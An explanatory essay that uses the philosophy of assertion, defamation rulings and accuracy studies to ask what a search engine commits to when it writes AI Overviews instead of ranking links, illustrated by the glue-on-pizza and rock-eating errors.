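# What an AI System Asserts When It Writes an Answer Instead of Listing Links

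## Links, written answers and what it means to assert

A search engine can respond to a query with a ranked list of links, ordered by estimated relevance and usually shown with snippets (short extracts from the pages). It can also return a synthesized answer, which is new text that a language model writes in reply to the query, usually drawing on pages the system has just retrieved. Google shows both on one screen, with its written answer, the AI Overview, above the links. Both formats can pass on the same claim from the same page, but they seem to differ in who makes the claim to the reader. With a list, it is the writer of the page, but with a written answer this is less clear, and the difference affects many things, including whom to blame when the answer is false. Philosophers of language call the act of claiming something assertion, and their work on it provides most of the terms for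 comparing the two formats.

A case from May 2024 shows the same material presented through a link and in a written answer. Google had just opened AI Overviews to all users in the United States when the query "cheese not sticking to pizza", which Digital Trends recorded, produced an overview with advice on making the sauce tackier. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* quotes the advice: "you can also add about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue". It came from a joke that a user called Fucksmith had posted on the discussion forum Reddit eleven years earlier. Anyone who reached the joke through a link saw the forum, the thread and the user name, and could judge the recipe accordingly, but the overview repeated the suggestion without that context.

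Google replied, in BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, that these were "isolated examples" from very uncommon queries. Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don’t.)* objected that looking for tips on pizza sauce is not uncommon. Many of the screenshots then circulating were fake, as Google complained in its blog post *AI Overviews*, but the post conceded that the glue advice was real.

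### From query to list, and from query to answer

A search engine builds a ranked list in five steps.

1. Index. A program called a crawler follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. From the copies the engine builds an index, much like the one at the back of a book: for each word, the pages that contain it. Modern engines also store a string of numbers for each page that represents its topic, so that pages on similar topics have similar numbers.
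2. Match. When a query arrives, the engine looks up its words and its topic and collects the pages that fit, often many thousands.
3. Score. Each candidate gets a number. A matching word counts for more if it is rare: "pizza" occurs on so many pages that it separates few of them, "sticking" does rather better. Other signals enter too, such as how many sites link to the page and how recent it is.
4. Order. The engine sorts the candidates by score.
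5. Extract. For each page near the top, it copies out a title and a passage that contains the query's words or answers the query, and shows them with the address.

The engine never writes a sentence about pizza. Other people wrote the text about pizza in the list, and their words appear next to the name of the site they came from. The score estimates how useful a page will be to the searcher, which is only loosely related to whether the page is true. A joke in a thread about cheese sliding off pizza can score well because it uses the words that people with that problem type.

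A synthesized answer starts with the same search systems that produce a list of links. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini language models write AI Overviews from indexed web pages, and Google calls the model "integrated with our core web ranking systems". The system runs one or more searches to retrieve pages, selects passages from them, and puts these into the model's input along with the query. The model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, p(next token | query, passages, text so far). The system also attaches citations, which are links or numbers that point to a source without showing how the passage relates to it. In some designs the model produces the citations as it writes, and in others a separate program links each finished sentence to the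 closest retrieved passage.

In that expression, the retrieved passages only affect the probabilities. They make some continuations far more likely than others, but the calculation doesn't require the finished sentence to appear on any page or follow from one. The model can therefore make claims that no page contains. It can misread a passage, fill a gap with something it absorbed in training, or combine two passages. Suppose one page reports that a drug lowers blood pressure, and another that low blood pressure causes falls in old people. An answer that the drug causes falls in old people might be right, but neither page contains that claim, and citing either would mislead readers. Where a program adds the links afterwards, the cited page may cover the same topic as a sentence without containing its claim.

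Google gave a more reassuring account, writing that AI Overviews are built to show only information "backed up by top web results" and that errors usually come from a misread query, a misread nuance or a shortage of good pages. It said they were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts shown in a box above its search results, but published no figures for either. One of Google's own examples shows how little "backed up" can mean. Hardly any serious page addressed the query "How many rocks should I eat?", but a maker of geological software had republished a satirical article that did. The overview drew on that page and linked to it. According to the BBC, it said that geologists recommend eating one rock a day. Nobody had meant this claim seriously, and the web backed it up only in the sense that a page contained it.

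The glue tip is similar. Each overview had a source for its central claim but presented a joke as advice. Weeks later, a question about how much glue to put on pizza still brought up the glue advice, this time citing a Business Insider article about the fiasco, according to a finding by The Verge, a technology news site, reported in Fortune (2024). The journalist had repeated the tip to report a blunder, and the overview presented it as advice again.

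The fixes Google listed in 2024 mostly affect which queries get an overview and which pages it draws on. They include using less satire, using less forum content where it could mislead, and showing fewer overviews for nonsensical questions. None of them changes how an overview words a claim it takes from another source.

Such answers now reach a very large public. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, and that AI Mode, which answers searches in a running conversation, had over 1 billion. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had merged the two into one search experience by July. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the Gemini app, Google's separate chatbot, passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. These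 counts overlap, so they cannot be added up. The figure for AI Overviews also measures exposure more than trust, since the text appears whether or not the searcher wanted it.

### What a speaker takes on by asserting

To assert is to state, claim or affirm that something is the case. Many philosophers, going back to Charles Sanders Peirce, have explained assertion as committing the speaker to the truth of a claim, a little like signing a contract. In *The definition of assertion*, the philosopher Marsili uses this idea to define assertion exactly. A speaker asserts a claim if and only if they utter an expression with the claim as its content, thereby present the claim as true, and thereby take on commitment to it.

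Marsili treats commitment as a combination of two liabilities. The speaker is accountable, which means that others may blame the speaker if the claim is false. The penalty is usually informal: the speaker loses a reputation for being trustworthy. The speaker also has what Marsili calls discursive responsibility. If someone fairly asks "Is that true?" or "How do you know?", the speaker must give reasons or take the claim back.

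A speaker can be required to defend a claim without being open to blame if it is false, and vice versa. At an office dinner, someone might bet that two absent colleagues are in bed together. If asked how they know, they can say it was only a guess and need not give reasons. But they can be blamed if they knew all along that one colleague was stuck at work and the other had never been invited. In a debating contest, a debater must defend the motion against every challenge, but nobody may blame them if it is false. Someone who asserts a claim takes on both liabilities.

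The requirement that the claim be presented as true answers an objection by the philosopher Peter Pagin to defining assertion by commitment alone. Suppose someone announces, "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed." This person has agreed to take the blame if Socrates did exist, and to answer challenges. Pagin argues that they still have not claimed that Socrates never existed, and Marsili largely agrees. The announcement would not be incorrect if Socrates turned out to be real, whereas an assertion that he never existed would be. Similarly, a company could promise to compensate anyone misled by its search results without thereby asserting anything in them.

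Marsili adds that accountability concerns what others are entitled to do, even if they can't do it. An anonymous poster who makes a false claim may never face consequences, but would deserve them if found. Having an excuse doesn't remove accountability either. Someone in the Middle Ages who asserted that the Sun goes round the Earth had good grounds and deserves no blame, all things considered, but an excuse only makes sense if there was something to answer for. Google's remark that the bad overviews came from uncommon queries reads like an excuse of this kind.

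A rival family of accounts defines assertion by a rule that speakers ought to meet before they speak. The best known is Timothy Williamson's, which Ball gives in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* as "One must: assert p only if one knows p." Sanford Goldberg's version, which Schlangen (2025) quotes in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, leaves the exact standard open. It holds that speaker and hearer both recognise that assertion requires the speaker to have some strong standing with respect to the evidence, and that each can see the other recognises it.

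Ball thinks the two families are closer than they look and combines them. On Ball's view, someone who commits to a claim takes on an obligation to ensure that it is true, which they do by knowing it. Ball also raises a problem for accounts based on giving reasons. A person who says there is a goldfinch in the yard can add that they see it, but may have nothing more to offer if someone challenges that too. They were still entitled to make the claim. Marsili's definition seems to handle this case because it requires answers only to challenges that the ordinary standards of the conversation don't already settle, and "I can see it" normally settles this one.

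The commitment account is more practical for comparing search formats. The knowledge rule raises the question of whether a language model knows anything, on which there is no agreement. Under the commitment account, one can ask who may be blamed for the words on a results page, and who has to give reasons for them, without a theory of machine knowledge. The account leaves open whether a machine can itself be committed. Schlangen, a computational linguist, argues that it cannot.

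### Quoting, guessing, implying and pointing

Several other things people do with claims look like assertion and fall short of it.

Someone who quotes a claim asserts that somebody said it, without presenting it as true. In the Business Insider article, for example, the writer was answerable for whether Google's overview had really recommended glue, not for whether glue is a good idea. A snippet is close to a quotation, since it reproduces a page's words under the page's name.

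A guess presents its content as true, in the sense that it can turn out right or wrong, but it commits the speaker to less than an assertion does. If someone says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara," a listener can ask "What makes you think so?" but it would be odd to ask "Is that true?", because the speaker had not committed to showing that it was. A written answer can include a similar hedge. "Some cooks might find that glue helps" would also have been terrible advice, but it would have committed its source to less than the sentence Google displayed.

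Implied claims are a harder case, and the glue tip contains both an assertion and an implication. On Marsili's definition, speakers assert only the content of the expression they utter and imply anything else they get across. A minority of philosophers allow for indirect assertions, though Marsili suspects that the disagreement is mainly about terminology. Taken literally, the overview's sentence presented as true that one can add glue to pizza sauce and that this makes it tackier, which may well be correct. The damage came from what it implied to a person who had asked for cooking advice, which was that adding glue to food is sensible. A bare instruction, such as "mix in some glue", would strictly have asserted nothing, because an instruction is neither true nor false. So a written answer can mislead badly through what it implies, and checking only its literal assertions will not catch every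 fault.

Pointing is furthest from assertion. A librarian who says "try the third shelf" hasn't uttered a sentence about the subject of the books there, so she doesn't meet even the first requirement of the definition. A bare link is similar. If a ranked list conveys anything about glue on the search engine's own behalf, it can do so only by implication, through the choice and order of the links.

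### Who utters, who composes, whose position it is

The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in his 1979 essay *Footing* that the word "speaker" covers three roles. The animator utters the words or otherwise presents them to an audience. The author composes them. The principal is the one whose position the words state and who is committed to what they say. In ordinary talk one person fills all three roles. When a press officer reads out a statement that a lawyer has drafted for a minister, the press officer is the animator, the lawyer is the author and the minister is the principal. If the statement is false, the minister has to answer for it.

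The roles fall differently in the two search formats. Here they are for a snippet of the Reddit joke and for the overview that drew on it:

| Role | Snippet in a ranked list | Synthesized answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animator | Google, through its results page | Google, through its results page |
| Author | The Reddit user | The language model, reusing some of the Reddit user's material |
| Principal | Nobody, since the post was a joke (for a serious post, its writer) | Disputed: the model, Google or nobody |

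Google is the animator in both columns, which is perhaps why the two can seem alike to someone glancing at a results page. They differ in authorship. In the list, whoever wrote the words is also the natural candidate for principal, so a reader who wants to know who stands behind the claim can look at the name of the site. The reader can't make that inference with the written answer. The Reddit user did not write the overview's sentence and never put its content forward as true, so although the sentence has the form of somebody's position, that position can hardly be theirs.

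The role of principal is easy to overlook because someone always fills it in an ordinary assertion. When a person makes a plain statement, with no sign to the contrary, that person is the principal. Readers carry this assumption over to text on a screen, and a language model that has learned from human writing produces sentences in the same form.

### Relaying and vouching

Speakers can decline the principal's role, and Ball describes a clear case. A person asserts something false, and a translator renders it into another language for a listener. The listener has no grounds to rebuke the translator, who never asserted the claim. Suppose instead that a friend hears the false claim, believes it and repeats it to the listener as fact. The friend may have a good excuse, having been misled, but still asserted the claim without being entitled to. The listener can therefore complain about the friend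 in a way that would be unfair to the translator.

The translator relays a claim, reporting that someone else made it without personally putting it forward as true. When the friend vouches for a claim, they present it as true on their own account, wherever they got it. Both may pass on the same information from the same source, so whether a speaker is relaying or vouching depends on how they present it. A translator's job makes the relaying obvious. Other speakers usually have to signal it in words, such as by naming who made the claim.

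Someone who relays a claim is still committed to reporting it accurately. "A Reddit user joked in 2013 that glue keeps the cheese on" would have been a correct relay of the post. "According to a Reddit user, glue keeps the cheese on" presents the joke as a serious claim, and whoever wrote it would be responsible for that error. "You can also add about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" attributes the idea to nobody, so it has the form of the writer's own advice. A link beside it would have shown readers where to look, but they would still have had to work out whether the sentence was advice or a report of the page.

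## What a ranked list of links commits a search engine to

A search company writes almost none of the sentences in a ranked list, so on Marsili's definition it asserts almost nothing there. Yet some complaints about search results are fair. If a link is dead, or a guide to Paris hotels comes first in a search for the Paris Agreement, the company is at fault, not whoever wrote the page. The company must therefore convey some claims of its own through the list's layout and order.

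### The claims a list makes about its pages

With each entry, the search company claims that a page exists at the given address, or did when the crawler last visited, and that the words in the snippet appear on that page. Both claims are easy to check, and the company alone is responsible if they are wrong. Copying the words accurately is not enough, because the program that extracts a snippet can leave out context that changes its meaning. If a page reads "It is a myth that bleach cures colds" and the snippet starts at "bleach", the company has misreported the page even though every word in the snippet appears there.

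The order adds the claim that, for this query, each page is likely to be more useful than the pages below it. In *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022), a defamation case, the High Court of Australia adopted the trial judge's account of a list "ranked according to relevance, as estimated by the ranking algorithm". The signals in that account include the user's location and search history, as well as matching words, links and freshness.

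A ranking is a weak claim. When no good page answers a query, the first result may be useless, and the company is committed only to the rest probably being worse. The order can also vary by chance. For *The Matter of Chance* (2021), Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa had 200 automated browsers enter the same four queries about the US presidential primaries into six search engines at the same moment in February 2020, from identical machines with no search history. The results differed substantially between engines. They also differed between identical browsers using the same engine, which the researchers attribute to randomness built into the engines. It therefore makes more sense to read the order as a rough estimate in which close neighbours could swap places. If it were a firm claim that page A beats page B, a company could be committed to that claim towards one user and to its opposite towards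 another at the same moment.

A ranking can be dishonest even if it is only a rough estimate of relevance. If a search company moved its own shopping pages up the list while telling the public that it ranks by relevance, searchers could complain that it had misled them, even if they couldn't show that any particular page was in the wrong place. They could make the same complaint about a paid link made to look unpaid.

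### Why the truth of a page is not among them

*Re-orienting search engine research in information science* (2024) notes that search engines set a very low quality threshold for including documents in their indexes. The trial judge in Defteros said that Google's engine could not evaluate what the words on a page mean, "including whether they are true, false, or defamatory". That is less true now that Google runs language models over top-ranking pages to write its AI Overviews, and a company that could check a page but doesn't is in a weaker position than one that can't.

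A search on whether eggs are bad for the heart may well return pages on both sides. If listing a page meant vouching for it, the company running the search engine would be contradicting itself on nearly every disputed question, and nobody reads a list of links that way.

A search result can also be useful without being true. A historian looking for a forged document needs the forgery, and someone who wants to see the original pizza glue joke needs the Reddit thread, even though its advice is bad. Many pages, such as a login form, a shop or a photograph of a kitten, contain little or nothing that could be true or false.

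For plain questions of fact, though, usefulness does depend on truth. A page with the wrong boiling point for ethanol doesn't help someone who wants to know the right one. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, counts accuracy among the things a ranking might measure, along with relevance, informativeness and quality, and observes that combining these into a single order is tricky. So the relevance claim depends on truth for some queries but hardly at all for others.

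### The argument that ranking endorses

*“Google Told Me So!” On the Bent Testimony of Search Engine Algorithms* (Narayanan and De Cremer, 2022) begins with an example. Betty asks her friend Ashish, whom she trusts on the subject, whether climate change is real. He sorts his collection of articles with the most useful on top and hands her the pile without comment. She reads the first few and forms new beliefs. Ashish has asserted nothing about the climate, but his sorting influenced what she now believes. Google does the same sorting for anyone who types in the question.

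They also imagine a site called Xoogle that sends each visitor to a random page. A visitor to Xoogle depends on the writer of that page just as much as a Google user does, but it would be strange to treat the two sites as the same kind of source. The ordering must therefore contribute something of its own. Their argument about what it contributes goes roughly like this:

1. Searchers mostly open the first few links. In the experiments they cite, people looked longest at the first result and clicked it most, and preferred higher results even when these were obviously less relevant.
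2. The pages at the top usually resemble one another, so a typical search exposes someone to only one or two distinct claims.
3. Searchers stop there because they trust the engine to put good pages first. In effect they treat the top of the list as a recommendation.
4. No settled convention determines whether recommending a page that claims something amounts to claiming it oneself. "I think this article is good for you" slides easily into "I think this article is right". Google's own accounts of its ranking appeal to usefulness and relevance in some places, and to expertise and trustworthiness in others.
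5. Searchers therefore act as if the engine had vouched for what the top pages claim, and form beliefs on that basis. Narayanan and De Cremer call this "bent testimony", a term they take from the philosopher Regina Rini's work on people who share fake news.
6. Since this is how most people use search engines, we ought to treat the engines as testifiers and expect of them the sincerity and responsibility we expect of anyone else who tells us things.

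The fifth step is only about users, and the paper does not conclude from it that search engines really testify. That step depends on the third, which is weaker than it looks. One study the paper cites found that people faced with a long list feel overwhelmed and use rank to make the choice easier. Someone who clicks the first link for that reason isn't relying on anyone's testimony.

Searchers can also see the site's name, the date and a preview, and may rely on those. Narayanan and De Cremer respond with an analogy. If a friend hands someone an opaque box and says there is a beetle inside, that person has only the friend's word to go on. If the box is transparent, the friend's word hardly matters. They think a search result is like a translucent box, where the person can see a small dark shape but trusts the friend about what it is. This seems right, and it means their argument is stronger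 for some queries than for others. Someone looking for the Wikipedia article on the Paris Agreement will find it in any position, but someone new to a bitter dispute, who doesn't know which sites to trust, has little but the order to go by.

The last step has a larger gap, because an audience's habits alone cannot commit a speaker to a claim. If readers took a newspaper's letters page for the paper's own opinion, the paper would owe them a clearer heading, but it would not have asserted everything the letter writers said. Step 4 provides better support, because a company that tells the public its top results are trustworthy has invited people to rely on them and can fairly be held to that.

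Munton (2023), in *Answering machines*, also holds search engines to a demanding standard, but the argument does not depend on engines endorsing the pages they list. Munton argues that engines shape how people inquire and the categories they think in by making some information easier to reach than other information, and that they are therefore subject to norms about knowledge that don't depend on whether the user is satisfied. On Munton's account, as Habgood-Coote summarises it, a search engine provides information about where one might find out about a topic. A company can get that information wrong even if it endorses nothing on the pages listed.

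### The reply that a link only points

Marsili, in *Retweeting*, takes the opposite view of retweets, which closely resemble links. A retweet shows somebody else's post to one's own followers on Twitter, now called X. Many journalists state in their profiles that a retweet is not an endorsement, and the disclaimer makes sense. If retweeting were simply agreeing, the disclaimer should sound as absurd as "When I said I agree that peas are legumes, I didn't mean that I believe it." People also retweet pictures of kittens, which aren't something a person can agree with.

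Both observations apply to search. A company can list ten pages and say that it vouches for none of them without contradicting itself, and many of the pages it lists contain no claim for a reader to agree with.

Marsili describes retweeting as "quoting by indicating". Suppose friends are deciding what to do tonight, and one points at a billboard advertising *La Dolce Vita* at the local cinema. By pointing, that friend tacitly guarantees that the billboard is worth the others' attention, and they have to work out why. The obvious explanation is that it correctly shows what is on tonight. So pointing at information normally implies that it is true, unless the context suggests another reason for pointing. Someone who points at a billboard they know is out of date misleads their friends without lying.

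This supports the other side more than the slogan "a link only points" suggests. The guarantee of relevance is very close to what a search engine claims by ranking pages, and it can carry an implication of truth. That implication should usually be weaker for search results than for retweets, because a page's place on the list can always be explained by its matching the query. A retweeter picks out one post unprompted, whereas an engine returns a whole page of results on request, some of which may contradict others.

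Frigerio and Tenchini (2023), in *Sharing*, deny that sharing a post is necessarily a communicative act, and compare reposters' responsibilities to those of people who copy and distribute things. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Online Communication* treats a retweet largely as amplification, because it pushes the post up the rankings whatever the user wanted to express. On either account, a search company can still bear some responsibility for the results it ranks. Someone who distributes leaflets can be partly responsible for the harm the leaflets do without having asserted anything in them, and a company that decides what millions of people see first amplifies on a far larger scale than any retweeter.

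### A false page, a one-sided list and a boxed answer

Suppose Betty asks Google whether climate change is real, and the first result is a page whose author maintains that human carbon emissions have little to do with rising temperatures. Most people would complain that this page should not have come first. They would be objecting to the claim that it was the most relevant, since Betty would have found some page further down more useful. Neither the endorsement view, on which Google has in effect told her something false, nor the view that links merely point, on which only the author is at fault, fits this complaint. If she had searched for "articles by climate sceptics", Google would not have been at fault for ranking the same page first, although the page would have been just as false. In the first case Google should fix the ranking, but it has made no statement about the climate to take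 back. Such cases are not rare. *Search Engine Responses to Conspiratorial Search Practices* (2025) cites research in which commercial engines often failed to stop conspiracy theories from becoming highly visible.

The one-sided list is a harder case, because everything on it may be true. Habgood-Coote imagines a library shelf labelled "Britain" that holds only books about England. Each book may be accurate, well written and relevant to Britain, but the shelf still gives a distorted picture of the country. Similarly, if a search returns ten accurate pages arguing for one side of a referendum, the relevance claim might hold for every pair of them, and the reader would still come away with a false idea of the debate. This matters in practice, since experiments have found that the order of results alone can sway undecided voters.

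Treating each link as an endorsement or a pointer doesn't explain this fault, because both views consider the links one at a time. The list as a whole also seems to imply that its first page is a reasonable sample of what there is to find. A reasonable sample need not be balanced, since a search on whether the Earth is flat should return pages that nearly all take one side. A company that wants its samples to be fair therefore has to form some view about which disputes are real, and can't stay neutral on every subject.

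The featured snippet, the boxed extract above Google's results, comes closest to an assertion. Google doesn't write the text, but it picks one passage from one page and presents it as the answer to a question. Narayanan and De Cremer describe such boxes as arguably "as close as it gets to a direct assertion from Google".

In an example of Marsili's, someone asks when a restaurant opens and a friend replies, "Jenny said that it opens at five." Strictly, the friend has asserted only that Jenny said so. But because this answers a question, the friend also implies that the restaurant does open at five, and the asker can fairly complain if the friend knows it opens much later. A featured snippet likewise answers a question with a quotation. The page's writer is still the author in Goffman's sense, but Google begins to look like a principal too. Some boxes show no source, as when Google answers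 "What's two plus six?" Only Google could be the principal there, and its answer seems to be a full assertion.

### Links and rankings in court

Judges have faced similar questions in defamation cases, where a claimant must show that the defendant published the damaging statement. The law defines "publish" broadly. In Australia, anyone who voluntarily takes part in communicating a statement publishes it, whatever they knew or intended. A newsagent could therefore publish a libel without asserting it. So if linking to a page does not count as publishing it, linking can hardly count as asserting what the page contains.

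In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), a Supreme Court of Canada case, the defendant ran a commentary website and linked in one article to pages that allegedly defamed Wayne Crookes. Six of the nine judges held that a link is a reference, like a footnote. It indicates that something exists without giving its content, readers have to act before they see that content, and the person who links has no control over it. On this view, only someone who repeats the defamatory material publishes it. Chapman Tripp's *Canadian Supreme Court says hyperlinking to a defamation is not defamatory* quotes a passage of the judgment in which a link by itself "expresses no opinion".

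Three judges wanted a narrower rule. Chief Justice McLachlin and Justice Fish would have counted a link as publication where the text around it adopts or endorses the specific content behind it. Justice Deschamps asked whether the link made the material readily available. In her view, only one of Newton's two links did, because it led straight to an article, while the other led to a site where readers still had to search for the articles. But Crookes had not shown that anyone read the article, so she joined the rest of the court in ruling against him.

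The Australian case concerned a search engine directly. In 2004 the authorities charged George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer who had acted for figures in the city's gangland wars, with conspiracy to murder. The next day *The Age* ran an article headed "Underworld loses valued friend at court". Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2005, but in 2016 a Google search for his name still returned a link to the article. The trial judge awarded him $40,000. She found the comparison of search results to a library catalogue useful, but thought Google was closer to a librarian who fetches the book and hands it over, bookmarked at the relevant page. The Court of Appeal agreed, and added that the search result enticed readers to click.

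The High Court of Australia reversed this five to two. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gleeson wrote that the link "merely facilitated access" to the article, as quoted in Chambers' *High Court rules Google is not a publisher in defamation case*. Mondaq's *Google LLC v Defteros* quotes the majority as saying that Google does not "direct, entice or encourage the searcher" merely by including a link.

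The ruling is fairly narrow. It concerned organic (unpaid) results, as Mallesons' *Only the link* notes, and the text Google displayed with the link was not itself defamatory. Sookman (2022), in *Google's defamation liability*, reads it as leaving a search company open to liability if its results entice users to click or, in context, adopt or endorse the specific page. A featured snippet that repeated a libel in answer to a question about the victim would raise both problems.

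In *Search King v. Google*, an earlier American case about rank, an internet company sued Google for lowering its PageRank, then a publicly visible score based on the links pointing to a site. Search King had been arranging advertisements on sites with high scores, and alleged that Google cut its score for that reason. A federal court in Oklahoma accepted that Google had acted deliberately but dismissed the case in 2003. It held that a PageRank is an opinion about how significant a site is for a query, that nobody can prove such an opinion false, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech therefore protects it.

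### The company's opinion and other people's words

Google won in Oklahoma because its ranking expressed an opinion, and in Australia because it had no part in communicating what it linked to. The two positions are consistent as long as the opinion is only about how useful a page is. Similarly, a critic who includes *Mein Kampf* in a list of the century's ten most important political books is giving an opinion about its importance and need not believe what it says.

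Google has also told the public that its results are a "reflection of the content publicly available on the web", according to Narayanan and De Cremer. A reflection expresses nobody's opinion, so this description conflicts with treating the order as Google's judgement. If the order is a judgement, Google is answerable for it at least as much as a person is for a guess. People may not be able to prove it wrong, but they can object if it isn't what the company really thinks. Google can't avoid that objection by blaming the algorithm, since it chose what the algorithm ranks highly.

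Marsili (2025) argues in *How online misinformation works* that reposting can persuade people much as posting does, while leaving the reposter free to disown the content if it turns out to be false. When asked why he had retweeted made-up crime statistics, Donald Trump replied, "All it was is a retweet. It wasn't from me." A search company benefits similarly when it attracts users as a place to find the truth, then responds to a complaint by pointing out that other people wrote the pages. In the United States, it has rarely had to choose between these two descriptions, because Section 230 protects it from most legal claims over those pages.

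For an ordinary list, the company can separate usefulness from truth by saying that it judges how useful each page is and leaves the truth of the page to its writer. This separation is very difficult to maintain for a featured snippet. When someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, a false "yes" is worse than useless, so a company that selects one sentence as the most useful reply comes close to judging that the sentence is true.

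## What a written answer adds to those commitments

In an invented example, someone asks a search engine whether a drug causes hair loss. Three pages are relevant. One reports a trial in which 3% of patients on the drug lost hair, compared with 1% on placebo. Another is a forum post by someone who complains of losing hair while taking the drug. The third is the drug's package leaflet, which lists hair loss as a rare side effect.

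With a ranked list, the search company answers only for the links, the snippets and the rough order, so it doesn't have to reconcile 3% with "rare". Now suppose the engine shows a synthesized answer: "Yes, it affects about 3% of users and is usually reversible." Whoever stands behind that sentence takes on six further commitments:

1. Each statement in the answer is true.
2. The connections it draws between facts from different sources hold.
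3. The pages it cites contain what it cites them for.
4. It gives each source fair weight.
5. It leaves out nothing important.
6. Any advice it gives or implies is sound.

On Marsili's definition, the answer strictly asserts only its statements and the connections between them. Placing a citation next to some words conveys that the cited page supports them. The answer mostly implies, rather than asserts, that it is fairly weighed, complete and sound as advice, and it implies this because it responds to someone's question.

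### Why a reply implies that it answers the question

The philosopher Paul Grice explained this kind of implication in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He held that people in a conversation expect one another to cooperate, and he spelled out this expectation in four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (Quantity). They should try to say what is true, and say nothing for which they lack adequate evidence (Quality). They should also be relevant (Relation) and clear (Manner). Listeners assume that a speaker is following the maxims, and infer whatever must be true for the remark to be a sensible contribution.

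In one of Grice's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats, someone remarks that they are low on gas, and another person replies, "There is a station around the corner on Main St." The second person doesn't say that the station is open and has fuel, but the driver will assume so, because otherwise the reply would be pointless.

Someone who has asked about hair loss reads the search engine's answer in the same way. They assume that the 3% measures how often the drug causes hair loss, since that was the question. They also assume that the answer includes any other figure they need to make sense of this one, and that there is evidence for "usually reversible". Readers draw these inferences even though Grice was explaining what speakers mean and a language model may not mean anything. A company that displays text directly beneath a question can foresee that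 they will.

The maxims can conflict, so a speaker may have to choose between giving less information than the listener wants and saying something without enough evidence. A careful pharmacist who didn't know whether the hair grows back would say so. The AI system seems to have made the other choice when it wrote "usually reversible," which makes the reply more complete and reassuring but has no support in the three pages.

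The opening "yes" also asserts a claim that the searcher worded, because "yes" takes its content from the question. Here it means "the drug causes hair loss". A "yes" accepts whatever the question takes for granted as well. If the searcher had asked "Is the hair loss from this drug permanent?", both "yes" and "no" would have accepted that the drug causes hair loss.

Even a neutral question can push the answer in one direction. The trial found a small difference in rates, which a plain yes or no doesn't convey. A system can answer "Does it cause hair loss?" with "Yes, in about 3% of users" and "Is it safe for my hair?" with "Yes, 97% of users have no hair loss." Both replies rest on the same trial, but they would give patients quite different impressions.

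The psychologist Stafford describes something similar in *Confirmation bias in search*. The search engine Brave answered "Is Keir Starmer failing?" with a plain "Yes", but gave a more ambiguous reply when asked whether Starmer, the British prime minister, was succeeding. Google seemed to call Sheffield both dangerous and one of the safest cities in the country, depending on the question, but other people who tried this did not see the difference. Stafford's informal test so far shows only that such reversals can happen.

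The evidence is firmer for questions that contain a mistake. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on questions drawn from that day's BBC reports. The models answered 88 to 96% of well-formed questions correctly. When the researchers added a subtly false detail to the question, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70%, and the model that accepted the false detail most often did so 64% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these, but users can easily provoke this mistake because people often misremember the news they are asking about.

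### Whether the statements are true and the connections hold

The three invented pages support much less of the hair-loss answer than its confident wording suggests:

| Words in the answer | What the sources contain | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (the drug causes hair loss) | More hair loss on the drug than on placebo in one trial; a leaflet listing it as a side effect | Reasonable, but weaker if the trial was small |
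| "it affects about 3% of users" | 3% of trial patients on the drug lost hair, and so did 1% on placebo | None as worded |
| "usually reversible" | Nothing | None |

The 3% figure does come from a page in the example, but "affects" turns it into a claim about cause. About 1% of patients would apparently have lost hair anyway, so the drug accounts for roughly two of the three percentage points. "Users" also extends the result from the patients in the trial to everyone who takes the drug, who may be older or on other medicines. Even the "yes" depends on the size of the trial, which the answer omits. With a hundred patients in each group, there were three cases among those who took the drug and one among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

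"Usually reversible" may well be true, since hair often grows back after people stop taking a drug that made it fall out, and the model could have learned this in training. But because "and" ties it to the 3%, a reader will assume that somebody followed up those patients and found that most of them recovered, although nobody did. An answer can imply a false connection between two statements that are each true.

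The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, lists such failures from real answers about the news in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). In one, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. In another, Copilot linked the reaction to the alleged salute with Musk's resignation as an adviser to Donald Trump, implying that one caused the other.

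The toolkit accompanied EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study with the BBC that had journalists judge the answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and some added questions of their own. Their journalists rated over 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The headline figures come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions:

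- 45% had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the reader.
- 31% had a significant problem with sourcing, such as a claim that the cited page didn't support, or no source at all.
- 20% had a significant problem with accuracy.
- 14% gave too little context for a reader who didn't know the subject.

The 20% figure is the relevant one for the first commitment, and it was similar for all four assistants. The sourcing figure is less representative of the group, because Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and each of the others had them in less than 25%. The questions also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do and which probably led to some of the odder citations. When asked who the Pope was, with a request for sources from the Finnish broadcaster Yle, ChatGPT named Francis,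 who had died the month before, and cited the Wikipedia article about Yle. The judges also had an interest in the results, since they worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using.

The results are also old for this field. In the BBC's part of the data, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the figures from October 2025.

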